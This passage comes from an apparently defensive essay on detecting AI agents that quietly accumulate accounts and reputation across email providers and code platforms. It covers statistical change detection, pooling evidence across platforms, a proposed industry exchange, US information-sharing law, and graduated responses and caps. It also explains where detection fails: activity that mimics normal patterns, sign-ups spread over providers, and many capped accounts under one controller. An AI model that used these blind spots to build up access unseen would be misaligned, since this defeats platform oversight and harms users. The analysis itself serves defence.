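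The normal rate may also change. In this example, a mailbox's total tends to rise once its rate exceeds about 0.33 a week. If better agents pushed the normal rate above that level, honest mailboxes would set off alarms everywhere. The provider could keep recalculating the normal rate from recent data, but if accumulation became common, the new rate would include it.

The suspect rate is also a guess, and a test designed for 0.5 accounts a week is poor at detecting a controller who opens 0.3. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) studies a variant for cases where the suspect rate is unknown. No variant can detect a mailbox whose sign-ups exactly match the normal pattern, because its average score never indicates guilt. A simple count also gives a newsletter subscription the same weight as an account that can publish software, so a practical test would score powerful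 assets separately.

### Why linking can help more than waiting

Suppose other evidence has correctly linked ten mailboxes to one controller, and each is used to open 0.5 accounts a week, independently of the others. If the provider adds their scores together, the average weekly gain is ten times as large, and the expected delay falls from 44 weeks to between four and five. The methods for linking accounts described earlier are therefore valuable even when they can't show wrongdoing.

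Wrongly linking accounts can hide guilty ones as well as cast suspicion on innocent ones. If only four of the ten mailboxes were guilty, the six innocent ones would lower the total faster than the guilty ones raised it, and the group might never trigger an alarm. If five were guilty, the alarm would come after about 33 weeks, and the provider would also suspect the five innocent mailboxes.

The links also have to come from evidence other than the sign-ups. If the provider searched a million mailboxes for the ten that had grown fastest and added up their scores, the group would look guilty by chance. Adding scores also overstates the evidence when the sign-ups aren't independent. If all ten agents joined a popular new service in the same week, the provider would count one event as ten pieces of evidence.

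### Pooling evidence between platforms

Controllers and honest operators can both spread their activity over several platforms. Suppose agents normally divide their sign-ups evenly among mailboxes at five email providers. Each provider then has to distinguish 0.1 sign-ups a week from a normal 0.04. At the original threshold, a provider working alone would need about 218 weeks, more than four years, to do this. If the five combined their scores, the expected delay would return to 44 weeks.

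Credit bureaus can give lenders this wider view because they match records using a common identifier for each borrower. Email providers would need agent identifiers or another reliable way to tell that five mailboxes belonged to the same controller.

Because the scores can be added together, each provider could contribute one number per controller per week and keep its logs private. *Secure multi-party computation*, a set of cryptographic methods for calculating with private data, could produce the total without revealing the individual scores. The providers would still have to agree on what counts as normal activity, and matching mailboxes across providers could reveal where someone has accounts.

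### The proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

Mittelsteadt and colleagues, in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose an organisation called the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE). Through it, AI developers, cloud providers and other companies that serve agents would share signs of malicious activity by agents, warn potential victims and coordinate their response. Industry would run it, perhaps with government funding so that it served the public as well as its members.

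The model is the Global Signal Exchange, an international anti-fraud body that Google launched in 2024. It has grown from 40 million signals to over 700 million, and about 60% of the signals its members share are new to the organisations that receive them. This is good evidence that companies hold different information and will share some of it. It is weaker evidence that an exchange could detect accumulation, because a scam website is much easier to recognise as harmful than an account that has only behaved well.

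For the technical side, Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a programme in which American electricity companies install devices that send network data to a central team in near real time. The programme covers about 70% of the North American electricity market. ACE members could install similar sensors where agents connect to their services, or run decoy systems and compare the results.

The ACE would be better suited to detecting fast attacks spread over several companies than slow accumulation. Its proposed membership centres on AI developers and cloud providers, but an agent's reputation grows on code-hosting sites and in online communities, which would also have to take part. Someone would need to keep records for months or years as well as share them quickly. Agents that run openly available models on private hardware would remain hard to observe. A large membership would provide more evidence,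 but companies share more readily with a small group they trust, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest an inner tier of the most important members. They also warn that a break-in at the ACE could expose private data and show attackers what it can detect.

### What the law allows companies to share

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of a cyber threat with the government or one another. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the protection covers antitrust law, which might otherwise discourage competitors from exchanging information.

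But the activity is protected only if it has a "cybersecurity purpose", according to *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, an analysis on the law firm Wiley's website. A stolen key used in an attack clearly qualifies, but an old account with a good record and slightly too many sign-ups may not. The narrow wording also has advantages. As Lawfare notes, standard definitions spare companies from negotiating terms in every agreement, and they also limit how much information about ordinary users companies can share under the law's protection.

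Companies must also remove information that they know identifies a specific person and isn't directly related to a threat, according to Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020). This could remove the names and email addresses needed to match accounts, at least until there is evidence of a threat.

In November, Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the law was due to expire again on 11 December 2026. The House version of the annual defence bill included a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version did not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants any long renewal to restrict government pressure on social media companies. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" among existing participants, but that the uncertainty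 might have discouraged new ones. Losing new participants would be a particular problem for the ACE, which doesn't exist yet. A global exchange would also have to comply with European privacy law and with national rules about where data may be stored.

In a more modest exchange, a platform that had caught an agent attacking someone could ask other platforms to look for accounts with the same controller. The legal case for sharing would be clearer, and the base rate among accounts linked to a known attacker would be far higher than one in 10,000. But this couldn't find a controller who hasn't yet attacked anyone.

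### Responses that fit weak evidence

Acting on every alarm wastes effort when most are false, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses this dilemma by analysing how long a company should wait before responding. A platform can also respond immediately but mildly.

An example with invented costs shows why this helps. Suppose each guilty account would eventually do $2,000 of damage, and banning an innocent one costs $500 in lost work and appeals. The table compares four responses under the original detector, which raises 90 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, and under a better detector, which raises 90 of each.

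| Response to every alarm | Cost per innocent account | Damage prevented | Net benefit at 8% precision | Net benefit at 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator a question | $5 | 10% | $13,000 | $18,000 |
| Repeat the identity check | $20 | 30% | $34,000 | $52,000 |
| Require a second approver for powerful actions | $40 | 60% | $68,000 | $104,000 |
| Ban the account | $500 | 100% | −$320,000 | $135,000 |

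At 8% precision, a ban does far more harm than good, while each of the milder responses is worthwhile. On these figures, a ban becomes better than a second approver only when precision exceeds about 37%. Even at 50% precision, when a ban is better overall than a second approver, the platform would ban 90 innocent people, many of whom would reasonably object that the overall benefit doesn't justify punishing them. Evidence of actual misuse is a fairer basis for a ban than a high score.

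Asking operators about their agents' new accounts can also improve the evidence. Suppose 95% of innocent operators can explain the accounts satisfactorily, but only half of guilty ones can. That would leave 45 guilty accounts and 50 innocent ones without a satisfactory explanation, so precision would rise from 8% to 47%. An operator who has simply lost track of an agent may be grateful for the question. A dishonest one can lie, but the platform can check a claim such as "we test sign-up forms for this client."

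Asking the question also warns a guilty controller, who might use the accounts before losing them. The platform could therefore require a second approver for powerful actions while it waits for an answer.

A fresh identity check is most useful when someone may have stolen or bought the account. It does little against a controller who has held the account from the start and uses a real identity. Passing a check also doesn't guarantee that an account is legitimate. When Facebook used SynchroTrap, some of the accounts that passed a check were later caught again.

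A delay helps only if someone uses the time. Nearly five weeks passed between the release of the xz backdoor and its discovery, so a three-day wait would probably have achieved nothing without an independent review. Delays can also hold up urgent security fixes, so there is good reason to let a second approver waive them.

### Do caps make detection unnecessary?

All these responses begin with an alarm, but a platform can also cap what reputation alone allows any account to do, suspicious or not. For example, an account with ten years of good work might be able to propose and review changes freely but never publish a release alone. The platform can apply a cap without accusing anyone or knowing the base rate. A cap also works against a single account that imitates honest behaviour perfectly.

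If caps can do all this, a platform might reasonably question the need for detection. That objection is largely right for a single patient account, where limiting the damage the account can do is a better use of effort than trying to guess its controller's intentions.

But caps apply to each account, and a controller may have many. If each account could do at most $1,000 of damage before anyone intervened, 50 accounts could do $50,000. A rule that requires two approvers fails if one controller runs both, so a capped system still needs a way to find linked accounts. Caps on one platform also don't limit what a controller can do by combining assets from several platforms.

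Caps also affect everyone. In the example, the 100 guilty accounts would do $200,000 of damage in total. Even a cap that prevented all of this damage would save almost nothing overall if it cost each of the other 999,900 users 20 cents. Caps therefore make sense only for rare and powerful actions that most accounts never need, such as publishing software or creating administrators.

Some people and agents need those powers to publish releases and run servers. A platform that caps everyone else's powers has far fewer accounts to watch. If 2,000 accounts hold such powers and ten of them are guilty, the original detector would raise nine true alarms and about two false ones.
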